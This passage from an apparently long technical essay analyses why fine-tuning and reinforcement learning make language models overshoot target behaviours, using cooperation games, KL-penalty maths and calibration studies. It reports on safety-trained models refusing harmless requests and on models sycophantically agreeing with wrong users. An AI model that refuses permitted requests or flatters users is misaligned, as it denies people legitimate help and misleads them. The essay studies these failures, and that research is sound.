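| 0.10 | 7 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 0.20 | 0.2 per cent | almost 0 |

With gaps of 0.10 everywhere, we would expect one or two overcorrections by chance in the twenty training scenarios and most likely none in the twelve new ones. Finding none in the new scenarios is therefore not evidence of stability.

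The absence of exacerbation needs a different explanation, because a student that barely moves should often appear to move away from the teacher. If the gap is 0.10 and the student closes 18 per cent of it, its true cooperation rate changes by less than 2 percentage points. Sampling error would then reverse the apparent direction 31 per cent of the time, or in three or four of twelve scenarios. Lore and colleagues report no such reversals, so the gaps in the new contexts were probably much wider than 0.10. They certainly were if the untrained student kept its usual bias towards cooperation in the sports story, where the teacher never cooperated in three of the four games.

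Wide gaps between the untrained student and the teacher could also occur if the trained student cooperates at the same rate in every context. If the untrained student cooperates more than that rate and the teacher much less, the trained student ends up between them. The new contexts may have shown no overcorrection only because the teacher's play in them was more extreme.

### A lower score without a change in behaviour

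Lore and colleagues' "out-of-sample games" are the familiar games with doubled payoffs. The trained student's average cooperation rate barely changed with the doubling, going from 0.72 to 0.71, so the doubling may not explain why their figure for new games is 28 per cent, down from 46 per cent.

The 28 per cent probably comes from the public goods game instead. If so, there is no fall to explain, because one percentage is a cooperation rate across twenty scenarios and the other measures donations in a single scenario.

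The ratio works well in that game. If each student gave 300 answers, as the teacher did, the gap of 1.51 units between the untrained student and the teacher is about thirty times its standard error, and the 95 per cent interval for the score runs from about 0.20 to 0.37. The student clearly moved part of the way towards its teacher, whatever the higher donations mean.

If the 28 per cent did describe the doubled games, the student's behaviour would still not explain the fall. Suppose that the untrained student cooperates at a rate of 0.78, the teacher at 0.65 and the trained student at 0.72, for a score of 0.46. If the trained student drops to 0.71 and the others stay the same, the score rises to 0.54. For the score to fall to 0.28 instead, one of the other models would have to respond to what is only a change of units. The teacher could fall to 0.53, or the untrained student to about 0.73.

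### What would establish that a student overshot

Two signed differences would be clearer than one ratio. The first is the teacher's rate minus the untrained student's, and the second is the trained student's rate minus the teacher's. If both differences have the same sign and neither confidence interval includes zero, the student has overshot the teacher's rate. Miller recommends reporting comparisons between models as a difference with its standard error and confidence interval.

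In Snowdrift among friends, for example, the trained student cooperated at a rate of 0.76. With 300 answers per model, the teacher's rate would have to be at least about 0.83 for the student's shortfall to be significant at the 5 per cent level. The untrained student's rate would then have to be at least about 0.89 for the original gap between it and the teacher to be significant too. Both rates are possible, but Lore and colleagues did not publish the actual rate for either model.

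Searching twenty scenarios for overshooting also makes a chance finding more likely. Even if the student matched its teacher perfectly in all of them, testing each at the 5 per cent level would still produce one significant difference on average. The simplest correction is to divide the 5 per cent by twenty. By that standard, the teacher's rate in Snowdrift among friends would have to be about 0.86 for the difference to be significant.

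Some of the sampling error is avoidable. When a model answers without reasoning first, Miller advises using the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers instead of sampling from them. These probabilities give the exact cooperation rate of a student that replies with a single letter, but estimating the rate of a teacher that reasons first still requires many sampled answers.

He advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under study. Lore and colleagues name high temperature as a possible cause of the irregular results, but lowering it can make the score undefined. At temperature 0, an untrained student with a cooperation rate of 0.85 and a teacher with a rate of 0.55 would both cooperate every time if they answered with a single letter, so there would be no gap between them to measure.

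Collecting more answers from the same trained student cannot show whether the same training would overshoot again. Lore and colleagues describe one trained student, and another run with the examples in a different random order might have produced a different rate. Suppose the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03 around an average of 0.72. A single run with 3,000 answers would estimate that average with a standard error of 0.031, while ten runs with 300 answers each would reduce the error to 0.013.

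If researchers still want the ratio, they need a minimum for the gap in its denominator. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that a valid interval of finite length is possible, up to a certain confidence level, if the denominator is known to exceed some positive number. It also cites an earlier proof that no informative interval exists without such a bound. For two rates near 0.72, each based on 300 answers, the gap must exceed about 0.07 just to keep Fieller's interval finite.

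However, choosing the scenarios with the same data used to calculate the scores would be a mistake. Franz warns that if researchers report a ratio only when its confidence interval is finite, the true confidence level can be arbitrarily low. They can avoid this by using one set of answers to choose the scenarios and another to calculate the scores.

All of these steps deal with chance, but a student can also appear to overcorrect because it cooperates at the same rate in every scenario. Suppose its rate after training is always 75 per cent. In a scenario where it started at 85 per cent and its teacher cooperates 80 per cent of the time, it has moved past its teacher, and collecting more answers or training runs won't change that. To rule this out, researchers could plot the trained student's rate against the teacher's across all scenarios and fit a line. A slope near 0 would mean that the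 student plays the same way whatever its teacher does, and a slope near 1 that it follows its teacher from scenario to scenario. A slope clearly above 1 would mean that it exaggerates the teacher's differences between scenarios, which a student with a single rate cannot do.

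## Why might training push a behaviour past its target?

Sampling error and a single rate for every scenario may explain all the overshooting that Lore and colleagues saw. Training can also push a model past its target for other reasons, which depend on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the target is the teacher's frequencies, so something else must cause a student to go beyond them. Reinforcement fine-tuning usually has no target frequency. It rewards one answer more than another without specifying how often the model should give the better one.

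### Copying has a target

Suppose a teacher cooperates at rate t and the student at rate p. The student's average loss per answer in supervised fine-tuning is

loss = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is zero only at p = t. Training lowers the student's cooperation rate when it is above the teacher's and raises it when it is below. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) gives the general version, in which the loss equals a constant plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the training data and the model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical.

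But the pull weakens near the target. If the teacher cooperates 80 per cent of the time, a student at 60 per cent has a loss 0.09 above the minimum, while one at 76 per cent is only 0.005 above it. Small misses on either side barely raise the loss, so other influences can easily outweigh the pull towards the target.

Supervised fine-tuning can bring a model close to a target frequency. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models for random numbers from stated distributions and trained them on numbers drawn from those distributions. The training covered 24 families of distributions, and one version used 16 fresh draws per prompt in each pass. On twelve new families, and on new settings of the familiar ones, the typical distance between a model's output and the target fell by a factor of two to four.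 One of the new families was the Bernoulli distribution, which has two outcomes with fixed probabilities, like a choice between cooperating and defecting. Because these results are averages, the models could still have overshot on some prompts, but the results show that training on sampled answers doesn't generally push a model's output frequencies to extremes.

### How a copying student could still overshoot

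Training repeatedly on a single example answer per prompt may cause overshoot. The loss is then lowest when the model gives that answer every time, even if the teacher would have varied its answers.

In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, answer 3,000 trivia questions and train on its own answers for five rounds. Copying itself perfectly should leave a model unchanged on average. But the entropy of this model's answers, which measures how widely it spreads its probabilities, fell by 60 per cent over four rounds.

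Sumit and colleagues traced this to training on each answer twice and to sampling answers without the least probable words. The model kept 80 per cent of its entropy per round in this standard set-up, 86 per cent with full sampling and 94 per cent with a single pass. It kept 88 per cent when trained twice on half of the answers, which takes as many steps as one pass over all of them, so fewer steps explain only part of the gain from a single pass. Entropy stayed flat when they combined full sampling with a single pass, though they tried this only once.

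Repetition is a weaker explanation for the games. Lore and colleagues had few prompts but up to 300 answers to each, and training repeatedly on those answers pulls the student towards the cooperation rate in that sample. If the teacher cooperates 80 per cent of the time, the rate in a sample of 300 answers has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Repetition could therefore account for small misses, but probably not for large ones.

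Sampling temperature could contribute more to the overshoot. Lore and colleagues sampled the teacher at 0.8, which makes its choices more lopsided than its underlying probabilities. If a student copies those frequencies perfectly and also answers at 0.8, its choices become more lopsided still, because the temperature is applied twice. For a one-letter answer, the second application raises the odds to the power 1/0.8. If the teacher cooperated in 80 per cent of its answers, the odds of 4 to 1 become about 5.7 to 1, and the student cooperates 85 per cent of the time. If the student cooperated 60 per cent of the time before training, its improvement score would be 1.25.

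This effect always pushes rates away from one half, so it can't explain the overcorrection in Snowdrift among friends, where the student ended up closer to one half than its teacher.

A shared update fits that case better, because it could give the student the common rate discussed earlier. Training changes one set of parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so a change that helps in one scenario can hurt in another. If the student can learn only a single rate, its loss is lowest at the average of the teacher's rates. When the teacher cooperates 80 per cent of the time in one scenario and 60 per cent in another, a student that starts at 85 per cent and moves to the average of 70 per cent overshoots in the first scenario, even though no other single rate has a lower loss.

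It is less clear that low-rank adaptation forces such a compromise. Baldelli and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters on 1,988 prompts with different distributions, yet their models still learned to vary their output with the prompt. Perhaps the student in the games had enough capacity but too weak a signal to separate the scenarios. Training a separate student on each scenario would help settle this, since any overshooting caused by sharing one student across scenarios should then disappear.

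The reasons in the training answers may also cause overshoot. If the teacher gives its reasons before its choice, the student learns to write certain reasons and then make a choice that fits them. A test that asks only for the choice skips the reasons, and the training loss never directly set how often the student should cooperate without writing them first. If the teacher gives its choice first, the mismatch is smaller, but the request at test time still differs from the one in training.

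Lore and colleagues also asked the teacher for its choices alone, to check whether its preferences were stable, but they report no rates from this check in their results. If the teacher's rate differs between the two formats, a student could match one and overshoot the other. Some evidence from safety training, described below, suggests that whether a decision comes before or after its reasons changes what a model learns.

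### Rewards have a direction but no target

Most reinforcement fine-tuning maximises the average reward minus a penalty for leaving the original model. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of answer y, π(y) for the new one, R(y) for the reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The second sum is the KL divergence from the original model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier λ for that constraint and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

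R(y) − β(log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for the new probability gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant, or

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(R(y)/β)

With two actions the constant drops out. If cooperating earns A more reward than defecting, training multiplies the odds of cooperating by exp(A/β). A model that cooperates 60 per cent of the time has odds of 1.5. With A = 1 and β = 1, the new odds are 1.5 × 2.718, or 4.08, which is a cooperation rate of about 0.80. The table adds other penalties and a second model that starts at 0.30:

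| β | Odds multiplied by | New rate from 0.60 | New rate from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 7.39 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | over 0.9999 | 0.9999 |

The last row is a success if the trainers wanted the model to cooperate as often as possible. To make it cooperate 80 per cent of the time, they would need a different penalty in each case, with a β of about 1.02 in the first and 0.45 in the second.

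The KL penalty coefficients used in practice are often far smaller than any in the table. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.001 as a common setting. With that coefficient, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other.

The formula also exaggerates small differences between scenarios. In the Stag Hunt with the payoffs given earlier, if the partner cooperates 60 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 1.8 points on average and defecting earns 1.6. If the partner cooperates 40 per cent of the time, cooperating earns 1.2 and defecting earns 1.4. If the reward is the model's own points and β is 0.1, a model that starts out cooperating 60 per cent of the time would end at about 92 per cent with the first partner and 17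 per cent with the second, a gap of 75 percentage points between partners who differ by 20.

These are the rates at the optimum, and real training can stop before reaching it. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves for a simplified model that, without any penalty, two widely used algorithms, REINFORCE and GRPO, end up choosing a single option with probability 1 if the training steps are small enough. This is because an option that is already likely tends to gain more probability from each update.

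With a penalty, answers that earn equal rewards should keep their original proportions. But the model may not be able to represent the optimal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a weak penalty then pushes the model towards fewer and fewer valid answers, because the high-reward distributions it can represent are concentrated on a few answers. This prediction is qualitative, and the two-action examples above don't depend on it.

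### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training is meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse harmless ones that look similar. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned four models on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones. They kept the requests the same and changed only the form of the answers to the harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that the trained Llama 3.1 model, with eight billion parameters, then answered. Each cell covers two test sets:

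| Training answer to a harmful request | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal first, then reasons | 2% / 2% | 39% / 41% |
| Reasons first, refusal at the end | 2% / 4% | 60% / 54% |
| Refusal only | 3% / 2% | 48% / 44% |
| Reasons only | 2% / 6% | 71% / 60% |
| Reasons that name the request | 4% / 5% | 80% / 72% |

Kim and Kim don't list the base model's rates with these, so the table can't show how much less the model helped after training. It does show that the form of the answers mattered a great deal. Moving the refusal from the start to the end, while keeping almost the same words, raised the first harmless rate by 21 points.

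Kim and Kim think that a stock opening teaches the model to react to surface features of the request. As evidence, they report that the first harmless rate fell from 71 to 44 per cent when they put a fixed "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons-only answers, even though the phrase is not a refusal.

They also trained five models, each with the refusal added only to training requests that contained one chosen word, such as "shoot". Each model answered fewer harmless requests containing its word than the reasons-only model did, by 6 to 24 percentage points, with 50 test requests per word. The largest drop was for "money", from 60 to 36 per cent, but most of that drop may not come from the choice of word, because the rate for "money" also fell to 42 per cent in all four of the other models.

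The closest parallel in the games is a student that plays every scenario alike. The safety-trained model reached its target on harmful requests, which it almost never answered, and carried its refusals over to requests with a different target. But the game student overcorrected in scenarios it had trained on, where the target was an intermediate rate.

### Disagreeing with users who are right

Models often agree with users who are wrong (sycophancy). Reward training may be part of the cause. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how human ratings can lead a reward model to score agreement highly, so that optimising for that reward makes the language model agree more. By the formula above, even a small bonus for agreeing would multiply the odds that the model agrees.

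Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether attempts to correct this go too far. They took 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly and added a user's tentative suggestion of the correct answer. In a separate test, the user's message contained an error, and they counted how often the model still answered correctly. The first number in each cell below is the share of correct suggestions that the model accepted, and the second is its accuracy when the user was wrong, both in per cent:

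| Method | Llama 2 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step, no training | 75.2 / 4.2 | 60.9 / 9.3 | 73.3 / 7.5 |
| Supervised training to disagree with errors | 35.2 / 20.1 | 27.4 / 23.8 | 46.7 / 21.6 |
| Rewards for correct final answers (GRPO) | 47.8 / 28.0 | 35.9 / 31.4 | 50.2 / 37.0 |
| SMART, the new method | 72.1 / 48.4 | 64.8 / 42.6 | 79.6 / 50.3 |

After supervised training, the models rejected most correct suggestions. The table shows untrained models only with the step-by-step prompt, which may make a model more likely to accept what the user suggests, so it is uncertain how much training reduced acceptance of correct suggestions.

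The same training also did not go far enough when the user was wrong. Without any misleading message, the models answered 48 to 57 per cent of the questions correctly, but after supervised training they answered only 20 to 24 per cent correctly when the user was wrong. Stronger training might have improved their answers when the user was wrong but worsened them when the user was right. The models seem to have learned to disagree more in general without learning well enough when to do so.

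### Correcting confidence too far

Overconfidence offers a closer match to overcorrection in games, because the target is a number that a model can miss on either side. In the self-training experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the original model was right on 57 per cent of 600 multiple-choice questions, with an average confidence of 96 per cent. They rescaled its probabilities so that confidence roughly matched accuracy, kept that scaling fixed, and measured how far the two drifted apart over five rounds. A positive number means overconfidence:

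| Training | Drift |
|---|---|
| Standard | +0.049 |
| Extra reward for spreading probability (entropy bonus) | 0.000 |
| Half of the answers, two passes | −0.003 |
| All answers, one pass | −0.017 |
| Two sampled answers per question | −0.069 |
| Focal loss, which gives less weight to confident words | −0.132 |
| Half of the answers replaced by reference answers | −0.190 |

Each figure is the average of three training runs. Accuracy stayed between 56 and 57 per cent in all of them, so the drift came almost entirely from changes in confidence. The last three methods turned overconfidence into underconfidence. With reference answers, the underconfidence was nearly four times as large as the original overconfidence.

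The result again depends on how calibration is measured. Without the initial rescaling, the original model was so overconfident that any drop in confidence looked like an improvement. Measured this way, mixing in reference answers reduced the calibration error by 0.072.

### What the remedies cost

Fresh examples are the most direct remedy for overshooting that comes from repetition. Sumit and colleagues trained on each answer only once without losing accuracy. Drawing fresh examples takes more computing, but Baldelli and colleagues found that training on the target probabilities themselves takes less. It took 189 training steps instead of 1,988, and at equal numbers of steps the two methods did about equally well. Both sometimes weakened the models' arithmetic. In games, using the target probabilities would mean training the student on the teacher's estimated cooperation rate instead of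 the 300 separate answers.

Stopping early can help too, but only if trainers monitor the behaviour they care about. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed models through ten passes over their training data and found that a score for how well confidence separates good answers from bad fell by as much as 0.29 from one pass to the next. Trainers who stop when loss is low could easily miss the point where calibration is best.

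Mixing in other data can cause overshoot by itself, as it did with the reference answers. Replacing a quarter of the answers instead of half still produced a drift of −0.139, though in a single run. Label smoothing trains a model to leave some probability on every alternative. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, found that it can preserve calibration during fine-tuning but does much less in some settings. In a single run by Sumit and colleagues, it overshot to −0.193.

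When a model fails to tell cases apart, examples that explain the difference seem more promising. Reasons that name the request roughly doubled the share of harmless requests that Kim and Kim's Llama model answered, but the share of harmful requests it answered also rose, from 2 per cent to 4 or 5. The rise was larger in their Mistral model, from at most 1 per cent to 6 and 8. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to reflect on safety before answering. They report fewer false refusals across 15 models, with safety and general performance intact, though the reflection makes the answers longer.

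Beigi and colleagues' method, SMART, also works on the reasoning. It searches through many possible chains of reasoning and rewards steps that make the correct answer more certain. It did best on both sides of the sycophancy test for Mistral and Qwen2.5, with small losses in coding, mathematics and general knowledge. The figure of 48.4 per cent for Llama 2 is doubtful, because the reported gain of 31.6 points over a starting accuracy of 6.8 would give 38.4.

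In reinforcement fine-tuning, a stronger penalty holds back unwanted changes, but it also holds back wanted ones. With β = 10, the model in the example above moves only from 0.60 to 0.62. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds the same trade-off in planning tasks, where the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy and can stop a weak model from learning.

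Changing the reward gives more control. Rearranging the formula shows the advantage that leads to a chosen rate:

A = β × log(target odds / original odds)

Raising a model's cooperation rate from 0.60 to 0.80 with β = 0.1 requires cooperating to earn 0.098 more than defecting, about a tenth of the advantage in the example. GX-Chen and colleagues use the same relation to make all sufficiently good answers equally likely, and they report better quality and more variety in language models and in models that design molecules. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome, which makes the final frequencies proportional to the rewards. Rewards of 4 and 1 would give frequencies of 80 and 20 per cent. Both methods require someone to decide beforehand how often each action should occur, which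 in a game means specifying a rate for every scenario.

A final option is to leave the training unchanged and rescale the model's probabilities afterwards. Sumit and colleagues chose the scale that restored the original spread of probabilities, which needs no correct answers. For the model trained with focal loss, the calibration error fell from 0.147 to 0.094, about the level of standard training, and the model remained better at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. A single scale can correct a student that exaggerates in every scenario, but not one that cooperates 74 per cent of the time in every game, because rescaling would move all of its rates together.

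## Does the model learn a value, an action or a label?

A model rewarded for cooperating may learn to favour the outcome that cooperation produces, the cooperative action itself, or only the word that stood for that action in the prompt. Tennant and colleagues offer unusually full evidence on this, because they trained on a single game and reported unfavourable results as well as favourable ones. They posted their paper in October 2024 and published it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They conclude that certain moral strategies carry over from the training game to others, but their controls support only a narrower claim.

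### What the rewards could teach

The training game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players scored 3 if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the other player scored 0. Each prompt contained a table of these payoffs, both players' previous moves, and a question about which action would achieve the highest possible score. Cooperating was "action1", in the first row and column of the table, and defecting was "action2". In the main runs the opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. Each run had 1,000 episodes of five rounds, and Tennant and colleagues averaged five runs for each reward. They excluded about one in six of their early runs because the model never produced a permitted answer.

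Two of the rewards described earlier take their names from moral philosophy. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points, because utilitarians judge an action by its effect on everyone's welfare. The deontological reward is the penalty of 3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, because deontologists judge an action by whether it follows a norm. The selfish reward is the model's own points, and a fourth reward combines those points with the penalty.

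From the payoffs we can work out how much more reward cooperating earned than defecting:

| Reward | After the opponent cooperated | After the opponent defected | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | −1 | −1 | always defect |
| Utilitarian | +2 | +2 | always cooperate |
| Deontological | +3 | 0 | cooperate after cooperation, otherwise either |
| Combined | +2 | −1 | copy the opponent's last move |

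Whatever the opponent does in the current round, defecting gives the model one more point than cooperating and the opponent three fewer, so it lowers the total by two.

The models learned roughly the behavior predicted in the table. The selfish models defected nearly every time, and the utilitarian ones settled into mutual cooperation. The deontological ones almost never defected against a cooperator, and they also tended to cooperate in general, although they were not rewarded for it. The models trained on the combined reward cooperated and defected about equally often but avoided defecting against a cooperator.

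The selfish models did badly even by their own payoffs. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects soon earns 1 point per round, while one who always cooperates earns 3. The training seems to have credited each answer only with the points from its own round, and in a single round defecting always earns one more point than cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, found the same tendency to defect in several other open models. When they rewarded each model for its own payoffs, the models came to play greedily in all three social dilemmas, including one where players could send each other messages.

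In this game, the utilitarian reward amounts to a two-point bonus for writing "action1". A model could earn the full bonus by maximizing the players' total payoff, always cooperating, always writing "action1", or always choosing the action listed first in the table.

### Four new games against a random opponent

Tennant and colleagues then tested the models in four games they had not trained on, where "action3" meant cooperating and "action4" meant defecting. Two of the games were the Stag Hunt and Chicken. In the third, Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers. If both choose Bach they get 3 and 2 points, if both choose Stravinsky they get 2 and 3, and if they choose differently they get nothing. The fourth was Defective Coordination, in which each player gets 1 point if both cooperate, 4 if both defect, and 0 if they choose differently.

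The opponent in these tests moved at random. Each model answered 50 prompts per game, or 250 across the five runs. Tennant and colleagues scored the answers by moral regret, the highest moral reward a model could have received minus the reward it received. For the utilitarian reward, they rescaled regret to compare games with different totals.

Suppose the opponent cooperates half the time, and measure regret from the highest total anywhere in the payoff table. The expected results are then:

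| Game | Total if the model cooperates | Total if it defects | Highest total | Regret from always cooperating | Lowest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag Hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 | 88% | 50% |

Tennant and colleagues report that the trained models had less utilitarian regret in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma and more in the three coordination games. The utilitarian models did better than the others in most games but poorly in Defective Coordination. A player who always cooperates, without looking at the payoffs, would produce the same pattern. In the Stag Hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, no player could do better against a random opponent, so the higher regret in those games isn't evidence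 that the models played badly.

In four of the five games, always cooperating maximises the total payoff. Only Defective Coordination can distinguish a model that values the total payoff from one that has just learned to cooperate, and the utilitarian models still cooperated nearly every time in that game.

A utilitarian could defend that choice only if they were very sure the opponent would cooperate. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, cooperating yields an expected total of 2q and defecting yields 8(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above 0.8. But the models cooperated even when the opponent had just defected. The threshold is also 0.8 if a model considers only its own score, so the question in the prompt gave the models no better reason to cooperate than the reward they had trained on.

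Tennant and colleagues say the models may have been unable to take the opponent's previous move into account, but that would not explain their choices if they had learned to value the total. A player who values the total and knows nothing about a random opponent's history should still defect in this game, because the expected total is 4 for defecting and 1 for cooperating.

The same arithmetic weakens the test of selfishness. Against a random opponent, always defecting earns the model more points than cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Defective Coordination. It earns the same in the Stag Hunt and less only in Bach or Stravinsky, where it averages 1 point per round instead of 1.5.

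The prompts may also be flawed. The examples that Tennant and colleagues print for the new games all describe a previous round in which the model defected against a cooperator, and give the result as 4 points to 0. That is correct for the Prisoner's Dilemma but contradicts the payoff table in each of the other games. In Defective Coordination, for example, both players should have received 0. The mistake may be only in the printed examples. If the real test prompts also contained it, they gave the models the training game's result for defecting against a cooperator, and a model's failure to adapt would be partly due to the prompt.

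A random opponent can't take advantage of anyone, either. Piche and colleagues point out that rational players will exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally. In the training game, an opponent who learned to defect against such a model would earn 4 points instead of 3, and the total would fall from 6 to 4. Piche and colleagues therefore trained models with Advantage Alignment, an algorithm that favours actions good for the opponent when the model has recently done well, and actions bad for the opponent when the model has done badly. Their models learned to cooperate while punishing greedy players. That policy is closer to what a trainer who cares about totals would want in repeated play, though the models still learned it in the game they were trained on.

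### A norm without payoffs

The models trained on the deontological norm had very low deontological regret in all five games, which is the strongest result in favour of generalisation. But the norm concerns only moves, so it requires the same behaviour when the payoffs change, and new games with different payoffs hardly test generalisation. A model that always cooperates never breaks the norm. The utilitarian models always cooperated, and they scored as well on the norm as the deontological models.

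Better evidence comes from what the deontological models did after the opponent defected, when the norm allows either move. In the new games, they mostly defected in that case and almost always cooperated after the opponent cooperated, so they had learned more than a fixed action. They may have learned the norm, or they may have learned to repeat the opponent's last label, which would produce the same answers.

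In Defective Coordination, the researchers called action3 "cooperate", but two players who both choose it get 1 point each when they could have had 4. Nothing in the payoffs identifies it as the kind or trusting choice. Yet Tennant and colleagues report that each model played much the same way in all five games, which they count as successful transfer. A model that treats action3 as cooperation in Defective Coordination must identify it by something other than the payoffs, such as its lower number or its place in the table, so the consistency there suggests that the models were not using the payoffs.

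### Swapped labels and a reversed table

In a separate test, Tennant and colleagues went back to the original labels but swapped them in the payoff table, so that "action2" now meant cooperating and "action1" defecting. The payoffs stayed in place, so a model that went by them would have switched labels. The selfish models kept choosing action2, which made them look very moral. The models with moral training looked worse because they also kept choosing the same label as before.

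When Tennant and colleagues trained a new selfish model with the labels exchanged from the start, it too learned to defect nearly every time. Training could therefore attach defection to either label, so the earlier result was not due to a bias in the original model towards one of them. Once trained, the models followed the label even where the payoffs contradicted it.

The new labels, action3 and action4, were meant to rule out this kind of memorisation, and the models played much as they had with the old ones. However, the lower number still stood for cooperating, and the actions appeared in the same order in the table. To separate these cues, Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of the rows, the columns, or both. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. When both were reversed, the selfish models cooperated about as often as they had previously defected,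 and appeared more cooperative than the models with moral training.

None of these changes alters the game. Tennant and colleagues infer that the models may have interpreted the labels by their relative position in the table. The partial reversals suggest that the models used several cues at once. When only the rows are reversed, action3 still comes first among the columns and has the lower number. When both rows and columns are reversed, the lower number is the only cue left. Two labels with no natural order, reassigned in each prompt, would have removed that cue too.

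### Choices where there is nothing to gain

Three more prompts included no payoffs. The first asked only for a choice between action3 and action4. The second added that this was a game with another agent, and the third also gave that agent's previous move. Several of the trained models mostly answered the first prompt with something other than a label. Most models gave one of the two labels over 80 per cent of the time on the second prompt, and slightly more often on the third.

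The models' choice of labels resembled their play in the training game. The deontological models mostly chose action3. When the other agent had last played action3, the deontological and utilitarian models repeated it more often than chance, while the selfish models chose action4 more often than chance.

Tennant and colleagues suggest that the models' values may have spread to anything described as a game. They also acknowledge that the models may simply have matched the new labels to the old ones by order, or learned to choose the lower number. These last two explanations fit better because, without payoffs or a story, neither action3 nor action4 helps or harms anyone, so a value would give the models no reason to prefer either.

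Tennant and colleagues also presented the Prisoner's Dilemma itself in several ways. The models played almost the same way when the payoffs appeared in sentences instead of a table. This is modest evidence of generalisation, because the models had no row and column order to rely on, but the lower-numbered action still meant cooperating.

In another version, two friends share a flat that needs cleaning. Action3 means cleaning it and action4 means waiting for the flatmate to do it. If both clean, the work goes faster and the flat ends up cleanest. If only one cleans, that friend has more work and the other gets a clean flat without doing any. If both wait, the flat stays dirty. The trained models' choices were closer to random here, but the selfish models still leaned towards waiting, and the deontological and utilitarian models leaned towards cleaning.

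The flat is the most natural of these tests, because a reader can recognise what "cooperate" means without any numbers. The lean is still hard to interpret, because cleaning again had the lower number and Tennant and colleagues don't report a version with the labels swapped. The story also may not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompt leaves open whether cleaning alone is worse than living in a dirty flat. For someone who hates dirt, cleaning alone would be better, which would make the game Snowdrift.

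In the last version, the model was told to assume the traditional payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, but wasn't told which label meant cooperating. The models' choices were again closer to random but still leaned in the trained direction. Because the prompt gave the labels no meaning, that lean can only have come from the labels themselves. The similar lean with the flat-cleaning prompt may have the same cause.

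The untrained model is a poor baseline. It often failed to give a permitted answer to the structured prompts, even when instructed to follow one of the two moral views. It did better with the flat scenario, perhaps because textbooks explain the dilemma through such examples. Training therefore partly taught the model to answer in the required form, which makes it hard to say how much it changed the model's willingness to cooperate.

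### Retraining a selfish model

Tennant and colleagues also asked whether moral rewards could undo selfish training. They trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this unlearning, meaning a change in the model's priorities rather than the removal of knowledge.

Cooperation recovered during the second half but did not reach the level of models trained on a moral reward throughout. Those models had twice as many moral-reward episodes, so the gap doesn't show that selfish training does lasting damage. The utilitarian version was less stable, which Tennant and colleagues attribute to the slower learning they generally saw with that reward.

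At test time the retrained models played similarly to the purely moral ones, but with more regret. On prompts without payoffs, models that had gone from selfish to deontological training tended to repeat the other agent's action4 after seeing it, as the selfish models did. The purely deontological models tended to repeat action3 instead. The earlier training may have had a lasting effect, or 500 episodes may have been too few to replace one label habit with another.

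These runs show that the behaviour is easy to redirect, but they can't establish that a model replaced selfishness with a moral value, because a new bonus for choosing "action1" would change its behaviour in the same way.

The models therefore generalised to a limited extent. They kept their policies when the payoffs, labels and wording changed, as long as the order of the labels stayed the same. The deontological models also responded to what the other player had done. But the utilitarian models showed no concern for the total payoff in the one game that could test for it, and swapping the labels was enough to make a selfish model look like a moral one. The models had two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, and a larger model might use the payoffs better. However, a larger model trained only on the original training game would still get the full utilitarian reward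 for always writing "action1".

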